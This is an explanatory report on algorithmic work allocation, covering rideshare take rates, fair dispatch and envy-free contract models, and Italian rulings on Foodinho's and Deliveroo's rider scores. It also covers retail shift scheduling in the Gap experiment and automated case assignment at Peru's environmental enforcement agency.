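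Trip records from three drivers can't establish what share of fares Uber keeps nationally, however many trips they cover. The companies and their critics may also be measuring different things. In the UK, Uber subtracts passenger discounts and outside charges from its share before reporting it to drivers, whereas the Oxford team did not. A discount that Uber funds therefore lowers its reported take rate without raising the driver's pay.

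A take rate also doesn't account for waiting time. A driver who gets 70% of the fares from three trips an hour may do better than one who gets 80% from two. *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026), by Gridwise, a company that analyses drivers' earnings, reports that Uber's average fee per trip in the second quarter of 2026 was up 14% on a year earlier, and Lyft's was up 26.4%. Drivers' gross pay per trip rose more slowly, by 7.6%, to a record $15.78.

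Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* reports from the same company's data that gross hourly earnings rose 4.1% in 2025. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025), from the labour advocacy group NELP, shows the average Uber driver's weekly earnings falling from $531 in 2023 to $513 in 2024. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, since weekly earnings can fall simply because people drive fewer hours.

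Gross pay overstates what drivers take home. HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025) estimates that driving for Uber in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland cost drivers between $6.34 and $7.26 an hour in 2024. That was 22% to 25% of gross earnings and left them with $21 to $23 an hour. The Oxford figures would also be lower with such costs deducted.

### Lyft's guaranteed share

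In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers at least 70% of what their riders paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges. If $1,000 remained after those charges and the driver had earned $650, Lyft would add $50. It also began showing drivers what each rider had paid and how much Lyft had kept.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies the change using 47 million trips in and around Los Angeles. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay the researchers. The policy reached Los Angeles three months before the neighbouring areas, so Li and colleagues could compare drivers who had it with drivers who did not yet have it. They estimate that it raised drivers' hours by 8.6% to 33.3% and hourly earnings by 18.1% to 80.6%, depending on the comparison. Lyft's hourly revenue from these drivers also rose.

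The lower estimates are more believable. Drivers came under the policy by finishing a trip in Los Angeles, so all of them were working that week, while some drivers in the comparison group were not. The data also appear to count weeks without driving as weeks with hourly earnings of zero. If so, a driver would seem to earn more per hour just by working in more weeks. The smallest effects come from comparing 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with their own records from a year earlier.

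The study measures drivers' hours only from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider, so it can't show whether drivers waited longer. The guarantee doesn't cover waiting time either. A driver who waits all day for one $10 fare and receives $7 of it has received the guaranteed share.

Greater transparency changed where and when people drove. The share of trips starting in busy areas rose 17%, and the share at peak hours rose 7%. Even drivers who had received more than 70% in every week before the policy increased their hours by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for the rest. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the split had an effect separate from that of the guarantee, though the problem with the comparison group affects both figures.

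### When pay varies from driver to driver

Two drivers on the same rates can earn very different amounts. If each trip pays £10 and the software gives one driver three trips an hour and the other driver two, they earn £30 and £20 an hour. The legal scholar Veena Dubal makes this point as part of a wider criticism of platform pay in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on such things as location, behaviour and demand. Her definition includes decisions about who gets which job, because these help determine hourly pay.

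Dubal's main concern is that companies can learn how little each person will accept. Kala (2025) compares this to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer will pay. Suppose one driver would accept £9 for a trip and another would want £12. A platform that needs both drivers and offers everyone the same rate has to pay each of them £12, or £24 in total. If it knows the least each driver will accept, it can pay £21 in total, and the first driver earns £3 less.

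Dubal argues from fieldwork with drivers that such pay makes their daily earnings hard to predict, and that drivers can only guess at the rules. She thinks it conflicts with the spirit of equal-pay laws and proposes a ban that workers could not waive. Publishing the formula would not address her objection, because two people could still be paid differently for the same work.

Some evidence suggests that pay differs between drivers in the same place. WFDD (2023), a US public radio station, describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. Binns and colleagues also quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' preferences and behaviour. The quote shows that Uber wants to tailor its offers,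 but not that it estimates the lowest pay each driver will take, and Dubal writes only that companies "perhaps" pay that little. Testing this would require many pairs of drivers with different histories in the same place at the same time, and the platform's records of what it predicted about each of them.

Economists who defend variable prices usually mean surge pricing, which varies by place and time rather than by person and can draw drivers to where they are needed. Uber's *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* used an outage that hid the surge-price map from some drivers in ten cities. It compared them with drivers who could still see the map, and found that seeing it accounted for 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go and raised their revenue on surge trips by up to 70%.

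Castillo puts the total gain from surge pricing, compared with a uniform price, at 2.15% of gross revenue. That is more than twice what drivers lose, so in principle those who gain could compensate them. But the argument for surge pricing depends on drivers being able to see the higher price and respond to it. Paying one of two brothers in the same room more than the other doesn't move drivers across the city. A platform could therefore keep varying prices by place and time while offering every driver in the same place the same pay for the same trip.

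### Dispatch that evens out earnings

A platform can also try to narrow the differences through dispatch. Suppose driver A has earned £100 and driver B £40. Two jobs come in, one paying £20 and the other £8. Reaching a job costs the driver £1, except that B is further from the £20 job and would spend £3 to reach it. The table shows both ways to assign the jobs, with earnings after these pickup costs.

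| Match | Value of the two jobs | A's total | B's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets £20 job, B gets £8 job | £26 | £119 | £47 | £72 |
| A gets £8 job, B gets £20 job | £24 | £107 | £57 | £50 |

Ordinary dispatch chooses the first match because it is worth £2 more, but the second makes the gap £22 smaller. An operator could build this trade-off into the objective by subtracting w times the gap from the value of the jobs, where w is the most total income the operator will give up for each £1 reduction in the gap. The first match would then score 26 − 72w and the second 24 − 50w, so the second is chosen when w is above 1/11.

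The totals are comparable only if A and B have worked the same number of hours. If A has been logged in for ten hours and B for four, both have earned £10 an hour, and giving B the better job would penalise A for working a longer day. A fairer measure is income per active hour, counting standby as well as pickups and trips. Leaving out standby would hide low earnings caused by the software sending a driver no work.

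If standby time counts, a driver who logs in and declines every offer has a very low income per active hour, and a rule that equalizes this income would send them the best jobs. The platform could stop counting a driver's time after a refusal, or count the fare they turned down as if they had earned it, but both fixes penalize drivers for refusing work.

Another rule is to maximize the lowest income. It also chooses the second match, since B ends up with £57 instead of £47. But the rule sets no limit on how much the other drivers can lose. If B's pickup for the £20 job cost £12 instead of £3, B would end up with £48, only £1 more than under the first match. The rule would still send B to that job, even though the two jobs together would be worth £15, compared with £26 under the first match.

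Evening out earnings over a day usually costs less than doing it in a single match. Suppose the same two jobs come in ten times, with A closer to the £20 job in five rounds and B closer in the other five. Always sending the closer driver to the £20 job earns the drivers £260 in total and leaves A £60 ahead, as at the start. If the software gives B three of A's five £20 jobs, A ends the day with £194 and B with £200. This costs £6, or 2.3% of the £260, compared with 7.7% for correcting the gap in one round. The saving depends on B sometimes being close to the better-paid job. A driver who always starts from a remote suburb would need an expensive pickup nearly every time.

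The platform could instead keep the efficient match and transfer money between the drivers. If A gets the £20 job and then gives B £11, they end up with £108 and £58. The £50 gap is the same as in the fairer match, but each driver has £1 more. A would object to losing £11 already earned, so in practice the platform would have to pay B out of its own share. Fairer dispatch therefore looks most attractive to a platform that doesn't want to fund that payment.

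The objectives that Uber, Lyft and DiDi describe add up benefits across trips and drivers. None of the terms they name compares one driver's income with another's. Their software could still make such a comparison, but there is no sign that it does at any of the three companies.

Dispatch could also follow an idea of fairness other than equal income. *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms* (Ekbatani and Caldentey, 2026) proposes giving priority for later jobs to workers who joined early, as a reward for putting up with low demand at the start. In the paper's model, this helps a new platform grow without subsidies, while equal pay for everyone slows its growth. The proposal is meant for platforms with a stable group of regular workers. Binns and colleagues found something closer to the reverse among Uber's UK drivers. Those who joined after dynamic pricing was introduced earned more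 per hour than those who had stayed through the change.

### Fair contracts

Equal earnings can still leave people with unequal deals, because the same job suits some people better than others. A £10 trip that ends near one driver's home may take another an hour out of their way. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2025) therefore defines fairness as the absence of envy. Each worker gets a set of tasks and a share of the reward for each, and no worker should prefer someone else's tasks and pay, judged by their own costs and chances of success.

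In the model, a task with reward r pays the worker a share α of the reward if it succeeds. A worker who succeeds with probability p, and for whom the effort costs c, expects to gain

αpr − c.

The operator keeps whatever part of the reward it does not pay to drivers. It wants to keep as much as possible, but it must assign every task and pay drivers enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Neither way of assigning the two jobs to A and B is fair by this test, because both drivers would prefer the £20 job, including B, who would have £17 left after the pickup. The operator could fix this by paying £14 for each job. A would then take the job that used to pay £20, B would take the other, and each would clear £13. Neither would want to swap, because B would clear only £11 from A's job and A would still clear £13 from B's. The total is still £26. But the £60 gap from earlier in the day remains,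 because envy-freeness applies only to the jobs being assigned now.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the tasks, an envy-free arrangement always exists, but it can be very expensive even with one task and two workers. Suppose a task is worth £100. X succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of £9, and Y succeeds 10% of the time at a cost of 50p. Offering X a 10% share just covers X's cost and leaves the operator £81 on average. But Y envies X, because the same deal would pay Y £1 on average, 50p more than Y's cost. A lower share would make X stop working, and a higher one would increase Y's envy.

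The operator therefore has to give the task to Y. A 5% share covers Y's costs and is too low for X to want. Removing envy worth 50p this way reduces the operator's average return by £71.50, to £9.50. If Y's cost and chance of success were both ten times smaller, the operator would keep only 95p. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore say that exact fairness can cost an arbitrarily large share of revenue.

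In this example, the operator can solve the problem by allowing 50p of envy, which lets it go back to X. Another relaxed rule allows envy as long as removing one task from the other worker's set would eliminate it. Under this rule, an operator with n workers can always keep at least 1/n² of its unrestricted revenue, which is a quarter for two workers but only 1% for ten. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict how much revenue a real platform would lose by being fair.

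Finding the most profitable envy-free arrangement is also hard for a computer. Castiglioni and colleagues give efficient methods for a small, fixed number of tasks, but show that in general no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue. A dispatch system that has a few seconds to match thousands of requests would have to use an approximate rule.

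## Ratings and scores that decide who is offered work

Dispatch systems assign jobs to workers who are available now. Many platforms also use workers' past behaviour to decide who can be available, or whose name a customer sees. They record customers' ratings, refused jobs, cancellations, lateness and hours worked, and combine some of these into a reputation score. Delivery companies have used such scores to decide who books shifts first, and freelance marketplaces use them to order search results. A worker with a bad enough record can also lose their account.

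Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, a decision by Italy's data protection authority, describes in detail one such score, used by Foodinho, the Italian company of the Spanish delivery platform Glovo. When the authority inspected Foodinho in 2022 and 2023, couriers booked their shifts, or slots, at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, and those with a higher "excellence score" had priority. The score had four parts, whose weights differed from city to city.

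| Part of the score | What it measured | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Customers' feedback | 33% |
| High demand | Time worked in the six busiest hours of the week, usually dinner on Saturday and Sunday | 17% |
| No-show | Booked slots for which the courier never checked in | 5% |

Each part of a courier's score ran from 0 to 5, and recent days counted for more. The software also rescaled each part so that the lowest value among the city's couriers became 0 and the highest became 5. If the values ranged from 4 to 5, a 4 became 0 and a 4.5 became 2.5. A courier's score could therefore fall just because others had improved.

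### How a small difference grows

Suppose couriers A and B each please 90% of customers in the long run. After ten deliveries each, A has nine good ratings and B, through bad luck, has eight. The platform ranks them by their share of good ratings and each week gives 40 jobs to the leader and 10 to the other. The table shows what happens if both please exactly 90% of customers from then on.

| | A's total jobs | A's good ratings | B's total jobs | B's good ratings |
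|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90% | 10 | 80% |
| After 1 week | 50 | 90% | 20 | 85% |
| After 2 weeks | 90 | 90% | 30 | 86.7% |
| After 4 weeks | 170 | 90% | 50 | 88% |

With 40 jobs a week, B would have reached 88% after one week instead of four. B keeps getting closer to A but never catches up, so B loses 30 jobs every week because of a single bad rating. In practice, luck would sometimes put B ahead, and A would then struggle to recover. Much of the harm comes from ranking, which ignores the size of the gap between scores. A platform that treated a difference of a few points as a tie could split the 50 jobs equally.

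Foodinho's score strengthened this feedback loop because deliveries counted for the largest part of the score. For example, two couriers in Florence might both have 5 for customer rating and 5 for no-shows. One also has 5 for contribution and 5 for high demand, while the other, who could book few slots, has 1 and 0. The first scores 5 overall and the second 2.35, although customers rate them equally. At the next booking, the second courier has to wait and choose from the slots that others have left.

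The score covered only the last 28 days on which the courier used the platform, even if those days weren't consecutive. A bad rating would therefore stop counting in under five weeks for a courier who worked six days a week, but would count for 14 weeks for one who could get slots on only two days a week.

Priority in booking matters only if slots run out. Foodinho maintained that couriers could book freely, but its own records showed full slots every day in Rome and Milan. Garante Privacy concluded that couriers with low scores had less chance to work, though it didn't estimate how many hours they lost.

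### Newcomers

A new courier has made no deliveries, so a score like Foodinho's would keep newcomers at the back of the queue unless the platform gave them a temporary boost. Established workers may resent the boost. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. One of those 21 said workers frequently complain about newcomers getting more orders and better pay. The researchers also came across a strike in Delhi by grocery couriers, who complained of a pay cut and said that newly hired couriers were getting better rates for identical deliveries. The company raised payouts and the strike ended.

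Some of the workers interviewed thought that the app gave more work to people who put in longer hours. This could be true even if the app also favours newcomers, since a platform could give them a good start and then reward whoever works most. The interviews are evidence of how workers experience the system, but a study would need the platform's order records to establish what the software does. Some workers suspected the platform of holding back orders just before they reached a bonus target, for example, but a chance lull would look the same to them.

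### The Deliveroo ruling in Bologna

Until 2 November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy also booked work by rank. *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo utilizzato* (Fava, 2021) describes how booking for the week opened at 11 a.m. for some riders, 3 p.m. for others and 5 p.m. for the rest. A rider's rank depended on reliability and participation at peak times. If the first group took every Friday evening session, none were left for the other two. According to Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, riders with the lowest scores had little chance of booking at all.

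Riders who failed to cancel a session at least 24 hours ahead lost reliability points, whatever the reason, according to *Italy*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's short account of the case. Three unions belonging to the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, argued that this penalised people who missed work for lawful reasons, such as a strike, a disability or a child's illness. On 31 December 2020, the Court of Bologna agreed that the system was discriminatory.

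Every rider had to give a day's notice to cancel, but some were much less able to comply. Someone who cancels to go to a party can usually give that notice, but someone who wakes up ill can't. A striker can cancel in time, but this gives the company a day to find a replacement. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

Deliveroo had already stopped using the system when the court ruled. The order declared the system potentially discriminatory, according to Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*. That finding depends on how the rules work, so it doesn't tell us how many riders lost shifts. Italy's data protection authority separately fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because the company was not open enough about how its software assigned orders and shifts, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

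A platform could leave protected absences out of the score, but riders would then have to tell it when they were ill or on strike. Foodinho's simpler rule let riders cancel up to a minute before a slot began without a no-show penalty. That helps a rider who wakes up ill, but the lost deliveries still lower the contribution part of the score. A parent who can't work at weekends also loses high-demand points, however well they deliver on weekdays. In November 2023, a court in Palermo found three of Foodinho's four criteria discriminatory: contribution, high-demand hours and no-shows.

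### The decisions against Foodinho

The data protection authority had first acted against Foodinho in June 2021. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* explains that both the excellence score and Jarvis, the software that allocated orders, made automated decisions about riders. The company had not given riders adequate ways to get a person involved, explain their side or contest a decision. The authority ordered the company to add these safeguards, check regularly that its algorithms were fair and accurate, and prevent discriminatory uses of customers' feedback.

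Italy's data protection authority also fined Foodinho €2.6 million. A court in Milan cancelled the fine because it was 7.29% of the company's annual turnover, and the court took the limit to be 4%. Portolano Cavallo, an Italian law firm, reports that Italy's highest court disagreed, because the percentage matters only when it allows a fine of more than €20 million. The highest court sent the case back to Milan to set a new amount.

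The second decision followed from the death of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who had a road accident during a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. After he died, his account received a deactivation message. Foodinho said that an employee had closed the account manually so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had sent the standard message by mistake. The inspectors then examined the whole system of scores and account closures. In November 2024, the authority found that the safeguards for automated decisions were still missing. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records the new fine.

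Foodinho denied that its decisions were fully automated and submitted an expert report showing that staff had made 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The authority considered this far too few for a company with thousands of couriers, and noted that staff were correcting scores or slots after the software had set them. Couriers could object to a customer's thumbs-down, but the app didn't show which order it came from, which made it hard to argue that the delivery had gone well.

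The company also maintained that refusing orders did not affect a courier's chances of work. But its records listed "reassignments", orders a courier had turned down or given back, among the reasons for disconnecting people. Training slides for staff described taking away a courier's guaranteed booking for a slot in which they had refused every order. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding workers or giving them less work because they refuse jobs.

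AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that researchers found a second score in Glovo's app that appeared neither on the courier's screen nor in the documentation, and that the company declined to comment on it. Italian inspectors later learned that Glovo's system calculated a rating between 0 and 1 from customer feedback, for use in countries with a different business model. In Italy, the app received the value 4.5 for every courier. Because the value was the same for everyone, it couldn't affect who got work and was probably harmless to Italian couriers. But Foodinho, the local company, learned of the score only through the inspection, which suggests that it did not fully understand the system it used to manage people.

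Glovo has since changed how couriers start work in Italy. Under the "free login" model described in Glovo's *Privacy Statement for Riders*, they can begin a session whenever they like, and the software chooses offers using their location and vehicle, the estimated delivery time, and the order's size and weight. The list doesn't include customer ratings. Couriers no longer compete for slots, but there is still a shortage of work. Suppose 100 couriers want to work during an hour with 120 orders. If the platform opens 60 slots, 60 couriers deliver two orders each and 40 get nothing. With free login, all 100 can work, and they deliver an average of 1.2 orders each. The work is spread more evenly, but everyone spends more of the hour waiting unpaid.

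Couriers who want compensation for the earlier years may find it hard to prove what they lost. In a Milan case brought by four riders, a judge asked Foodinho for records of shifts and the incentive system. LaPresse (2026) reports that the company had begun deleting the data in May 2025 on its privacy officer's instructions. The company said the records no longer existed because it had abolished the system. The riders' lawyers called this implausible, since the company had produced such data in a similar case.

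### Search ranking on freelance marketplaces

On Upwork and Taskrabbit, clients choose whom to hire, but the platform's ranking influences whom they consider. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) reports that Upwork's Job Success Score affects where a freelancer appears in search results and their chances of getting new projects. Taskrabbit's guidance lists availability, location, pricing and "business factors" as ranking factors.

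If clients look at only the first ten names, a freelancer who slips from tenth to eleventh gets no invitations from that search, even if their score has barely changed. Without new jobs, the freelancer gets no new reviews that could raise the score. Wang cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, which found that ratings and rankings steered work away from lower-rated freelancers. Some of them stayed on the platform while their livelihoods were at risk.

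This kind of exclusion is harder to prove than a closed account, because weaker demand, a change to the freelancer's profile, different tastes among clients or a lower rank can each leave a freelancer without bookings. Wang suggests recording the date of each change in rank or eligibility, along with the type of job and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then check whether bookings fell for everyone in that line of work or only for the person who had dropped in the ranking.

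### Automated deactivation

Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022. That is equal to 17% of the 36,545 couriers who delivered for it that year, although some of the accounts may have been dormant. Its software also automatically imposed 53,861 temporary blocks, for example when a courier's documents had expired or the courier was holding too much cash from customers.

Permanent deactivation usually began with an email that gave the courier six days to reply, with the account suspended in the meantime. Foodinho said its staff checked these cases by hand. Its expert report appeared to confirm this, but the experts had searched only for records containing a staff member's email address, so their sample would have missed any account the software had closed by itself.

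In India, Kumar and Narayanan heard of systems that can end a worker's access after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal. One interviewee said platforms had deactivated workers without explanation, sometimes after the workers had complained or joined a protest. A driver described losing access when a customer reports an accident, even if someone else caused it. These individual accounts don't show how common such cases are, but they point to a weakness in any rule that counts incidents regardless of who was at fault.

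Platforms ask for selfies to check that the registered worker is doing the job, but these checks can penalise legitimate workers and miss people using someone else's account. One worker in the Indian study said the check had penalised him for not wearing the company T-shirt when he was wearing it, and another said a friend sometimes used his account without being detected. At Foodinho, a bug closed the app during facial recognition, and the system counted this as a failed attempt. The company suspended the checks in July 2022 because they could block couriers who had done nothing wrong.

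### Do the scores measure quality?

Platforms have good reasons to keep records on workers. A courier who books a slot and doesn't turn up leaves customers waiting and, as Foodinho pointed out, takes a place that another courier wanted. Some people rent out their accounts, and others use bots to grab slots in less than a second. The Star's *The delivery apps making gig work a 'digital wild west'* (2022) reports that outside apps let riders pay to book jobs. According to union leaders, about a dozen Glovo riders in the town of Rieti lost their incomes as a result. Safety is another reason to keep records. One person interviewed for the Indian study described platforms that log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue.

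These arguments justify particular checks more than they justify a combined score like Foodinho's. In Florence, no-shows were the score's most direct measure of reliability but counted for only 5% of it, while how much and when a courier worked counted for 62%. A courier could make up for missed slots by working more weekends. Couriers may well get better at the job by completing many deliveries, but the number they complete also depends on which slots their score allowed them to book.

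The Italian cases were about fairness and safeguards, so they don't settle whether the scores predicted good service. This is hard to tell from ordinary records, because high and low scorers work different hours and serve different customers. An operator could test it by offering a few randomly chosen slots without regard to score. If low scorers were as punctual as high scorers in those slots and drew no more complaints, the score would be a poor guide to quality.

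Even a score that predicts future ratings may be predicting customers' prejudices. Foodinho claimed that its score carried no risk of discrimination because none of its inputs reflected sex, religion, ethnic origin or similar characteristics, even indirectly. The authority replied that customer feedback depends on how customers perceive the rider, and that measures of delivery performance can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how biased Foodinho's customers were.

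Because Foodinho stretched its scores, a small bias in customer ratings could have had a large effect. If ratings in a city ran from 4.8 to 5, prejudice that lowered a courier's average by 0.1 would take 2.5 points off the stretched rating. With Florence's weights, the courier's total score would fall by about 0.8 out of 5. The software would pass on the bias without receiving the courier's ethnicity or sex. An auditor could detect it by comparing ratings for couriers from different groups who had delivered similar orders equally quickly and accurately.

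## Shift scheduling and task assignment by employers' software

Shops, warehouses, hospitals and government offices also use software to assign work, mostly to employees who can't decline a job and wait for the next one. Researchers call this algorithmic management, a term that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin argued in 2020 that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, as supervisors have always done, but faster and in ways that workers find harder to see. Eurofound describes direction on online platforms as determining which tasks need doing, in what order and by when, which is much the same as what an employer's rota does.

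How common the software is depends on how it is defined. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. This definition is broad enough to include firms whose only tool records working hours. In the four European countries, 69% of firms used tools that give instructions, including rotas and tasks.

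Workers report less automated scheduling and task allocation than firms do. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software automatically sets the shifts of 24% of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21%. The survey covered 70,316 people, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The two surveys are compatible because a firm that schedules one department by software counts as a user even if most of its staff never deal with the system.

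### How software draws up a rota

Scheduling software starts with a forecast. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how US retailers make one. To plan week 20, a company takes a store's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of the previous year and adjusts them for factors such as business trends and the weather. It then converts the forecast into hours of work. If the store expects 36 customers between 5:00 and 5:15 p.m., and a cashier can serve ten in that time, it needs 3.6 cashiers, which the software rounds up to four. Repeating this calculation for every quarter-hour gives the week's staffing.

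The software then looks for the set of shifts that provides this staffing for the lowest total wages. This is a version of the assignment problem, with a cost to minimize instead of a value to maximize. Enough people must be at work in every quarter-hour, and the rota must comply with the law on working hours and rest and fit the times when each employee is available.

This objective favours short shifts. Suppose the shop needs four cashiers from 5 to 7 p.m. and two from 7 to 9 p.m. Scheduling four people for the full four hours costs 16 hours' pay. If two of them go home at 7, the shop pays for only 12 hours, but those two have travelled to work for two hours' pay. A minimum shift length would prevent this but could cost the employer up to four hours' pay.

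Williams and colleagues found that retailers' software usually gives hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers. At the clothing chain Gap, only 5% of sales and stock staff in the stores they studied worked full-time. Part-timers generally offer to work more hours than a store has to fill, so the software spreads the hours across many people. If 60 hours are left, three people can work 20 each or six can work 10 each for the same total wages. With six, the manager has more people to call when someone is ill, but each earns half as much.

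### Why the hours keep changing

Scheduling software that minimizes only wages assigns no cost to changing people's hours. Suppose repeating last week's rota would cost £600, while a new one that follows this week's forecast more closely would cost £585 but move ten shifts. The software would choose the new rota to save £15. If the employer added £2 to the objective for every moved shift, the new rota would count as £605 and the software would keep the old one. Any charge above £1.50 a shift would have the same effect. Without a charge, the software may replace a familiar rota even when the new one saves nothing.

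Much of the burden of unstable schedules falls on employees. Williams and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 80% of US hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. For someone who usually works 20 hours a week, that is between seven and eight hours' pay. Two in five learned their schedule a week or less in advance. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* reports that the Gap research also linked poor schedules to poor sleep.

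Some retailers used on-call shifts, which they could cancel a few hours before the start. Employees had to keep the time free but were paid only if the shop turned out to be busy.

Unstable hours also cost the employer money, though these costs are harder to trace than wages. Staff who work irregularly may not know where the stock is, and those who leave have to be replaced. Short hours make people less available. Nearly half of Gap's part-timers had a second job, so they could be due there when a manager needed someone to stay late.

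The software is not the only cause of unstable shifts. Changes in customer numbers explained just 30% of the week-to-week variation in Gap stores' payroll hours, and managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. Deliveries, promotions and executives' visits often changed after managers had published the rota. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit and added at least 100 hours of work to prepare. Charging for moved shifts would not stop this unless the departments that caused the changes also had to pay.

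### The Gap experiment

Gap let Williams and colleagues test whether steadier hours would hurt its business. In October 2015, before the main experiment, the company told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts. The experiment then ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago until August 2016. Nine stores served as controls and 19 adopted further measures. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the stores, while the other three had piloted the measures and kept them.

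Managers in the 19 stores tried to use the same start and finish times every day and to give each person similar shifts from week to week. They offered some part-timers an informal guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without going through a manager, and 13 stores received extra staffing at times when the researchers expected it to raise sales.

Gap did not change its scheduling software. To make hours steadier, managers usually had to override the software by changing part or all of the schedule it produced.

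The peer-reviewed paper *Doing Well by Doing Good* reports that sales rose 3.3%, hours of labour fell 1.8%, and sales per hour worked rose 5.1%. The 2018 report had put the increase in sales at 7%, but the later analysis is more reliable. The control stores had also given up on-call shifts and short notice, so these gains exclude any effect of those two changes. The experiment tested the measures together, so it can't separate the effect of steadier hours from that of the extra staff.

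Schedules became only a little steadier. In the best quarter, 38% of shifts in the treatment stores still started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 43% in the control stores. Either small improvements in steadiness help a shop a lot, or other parts of the package produced much of the benefit.

The staff gained more control but not more pay. Three-quarters of those surveyed in the treatment stores said they had a say in which days they worked, compared with two-thirds in the control stores. The 77 people who received the 20-hour guarantee increased their average hours from 21 a week to 26. But in the spring of 2016, when the measures were at their peak, the average employee worked 18.3 hours a week in a treatment store and 19.9 in a control store. About half of part-timers wanted more hours, so some of them lost hours they wanted when Gap saved on labour.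 Others may have been glad to give shifts away, which the app made easier.

Colleagues picked up 72% of the shifts that staff posted on the app at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than 24 hours ahead. Weekend closing shifts were harder to give away. When nobody took a shift, 71% of the people surveyed said they worked it themselves. This problem would be more serious on a hospital ward, where nurses can trade night shifts through an app but someone still has to work them. The Joint Research Centre found high levels of automated direction, which includes shift allocation, in the health sector.

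### When managers know more than the software

Gap's managers had been changing the software's rotas long before the experiment, often because the program didn't account for people's skills. One manager wished it would remember who worked where. Earlier research cited by Williams and colleagues found that managers at a different retailer edited 70% of schedules. Steadier rotas took less time to prepare. The manager of a medium-sized Gap store said that writing the schedule now took an hour and a half instead of three or four hours.

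Managers' changes can also reflect favouritism or habit, so frequent overrides don't prove that the software is wrong. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared assignment by managers with assignment by software at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare penalties against companies. The agency had hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear a backlog, and it suspected that managers were dividing the work unevenly.

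The agency's new software treated the backlog as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fit the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. Each analyst had a limited number of working days, and each case had an estimate of how many days it would take. The software produced many possible sets of case lists, and the agency chose the set with the highest projected output among those that did not leave too many cases at risk of expiring.

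The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The software first drew up lists of cases for all the analysts. The agency then erased the lists for a randomly chosen group, which ended up with 39 analysts, and asked managers to distribute those cases themselves. The other 56 analysts kept the software's lists.

Analysts with lists from managers finished 44% of their cases by the end of 2023, and those with lists from the software finished 38%. After adjusting for differences in cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated the gap at 5 percentage points. If the method of assignment made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so there is no sign that the managers' analysts were rushing.

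The most likely explanation is that managers gave the complex cases to the right people. Experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a given complex case when managers assigned the work, but only 3 points more likely when the software did. Suppose an experienced analyst needs 10 days for a complex case and 5 for a simple one, while a newcomer needs 20 and 6. The two cases take 16 days of work in total if the experienced analyst does the complex one, and 25 if the newcomer does. Software that estimates the time from the case alone gives both arrangements the same score.

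Peru's software worked this way, using estimates that depended on a case's complexity. It had little alternative for 34 of the analysts, because the agency had not yet hired them when it drew up the lists. In one analysis, nearly all the lost output came from complex cases, but another in the same paper found no significant difference between complex and simple cases. The explanation is therefore plausible but not settled.

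Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as who writes well or copes with deadlines. But the pattern they measured involved years of experience, which was already in the agency's personnel records. A better algorithm could have used those records, at least for existing staff. The managers also had only part of the department to assign, so they may have matched cases more carefully than usual.

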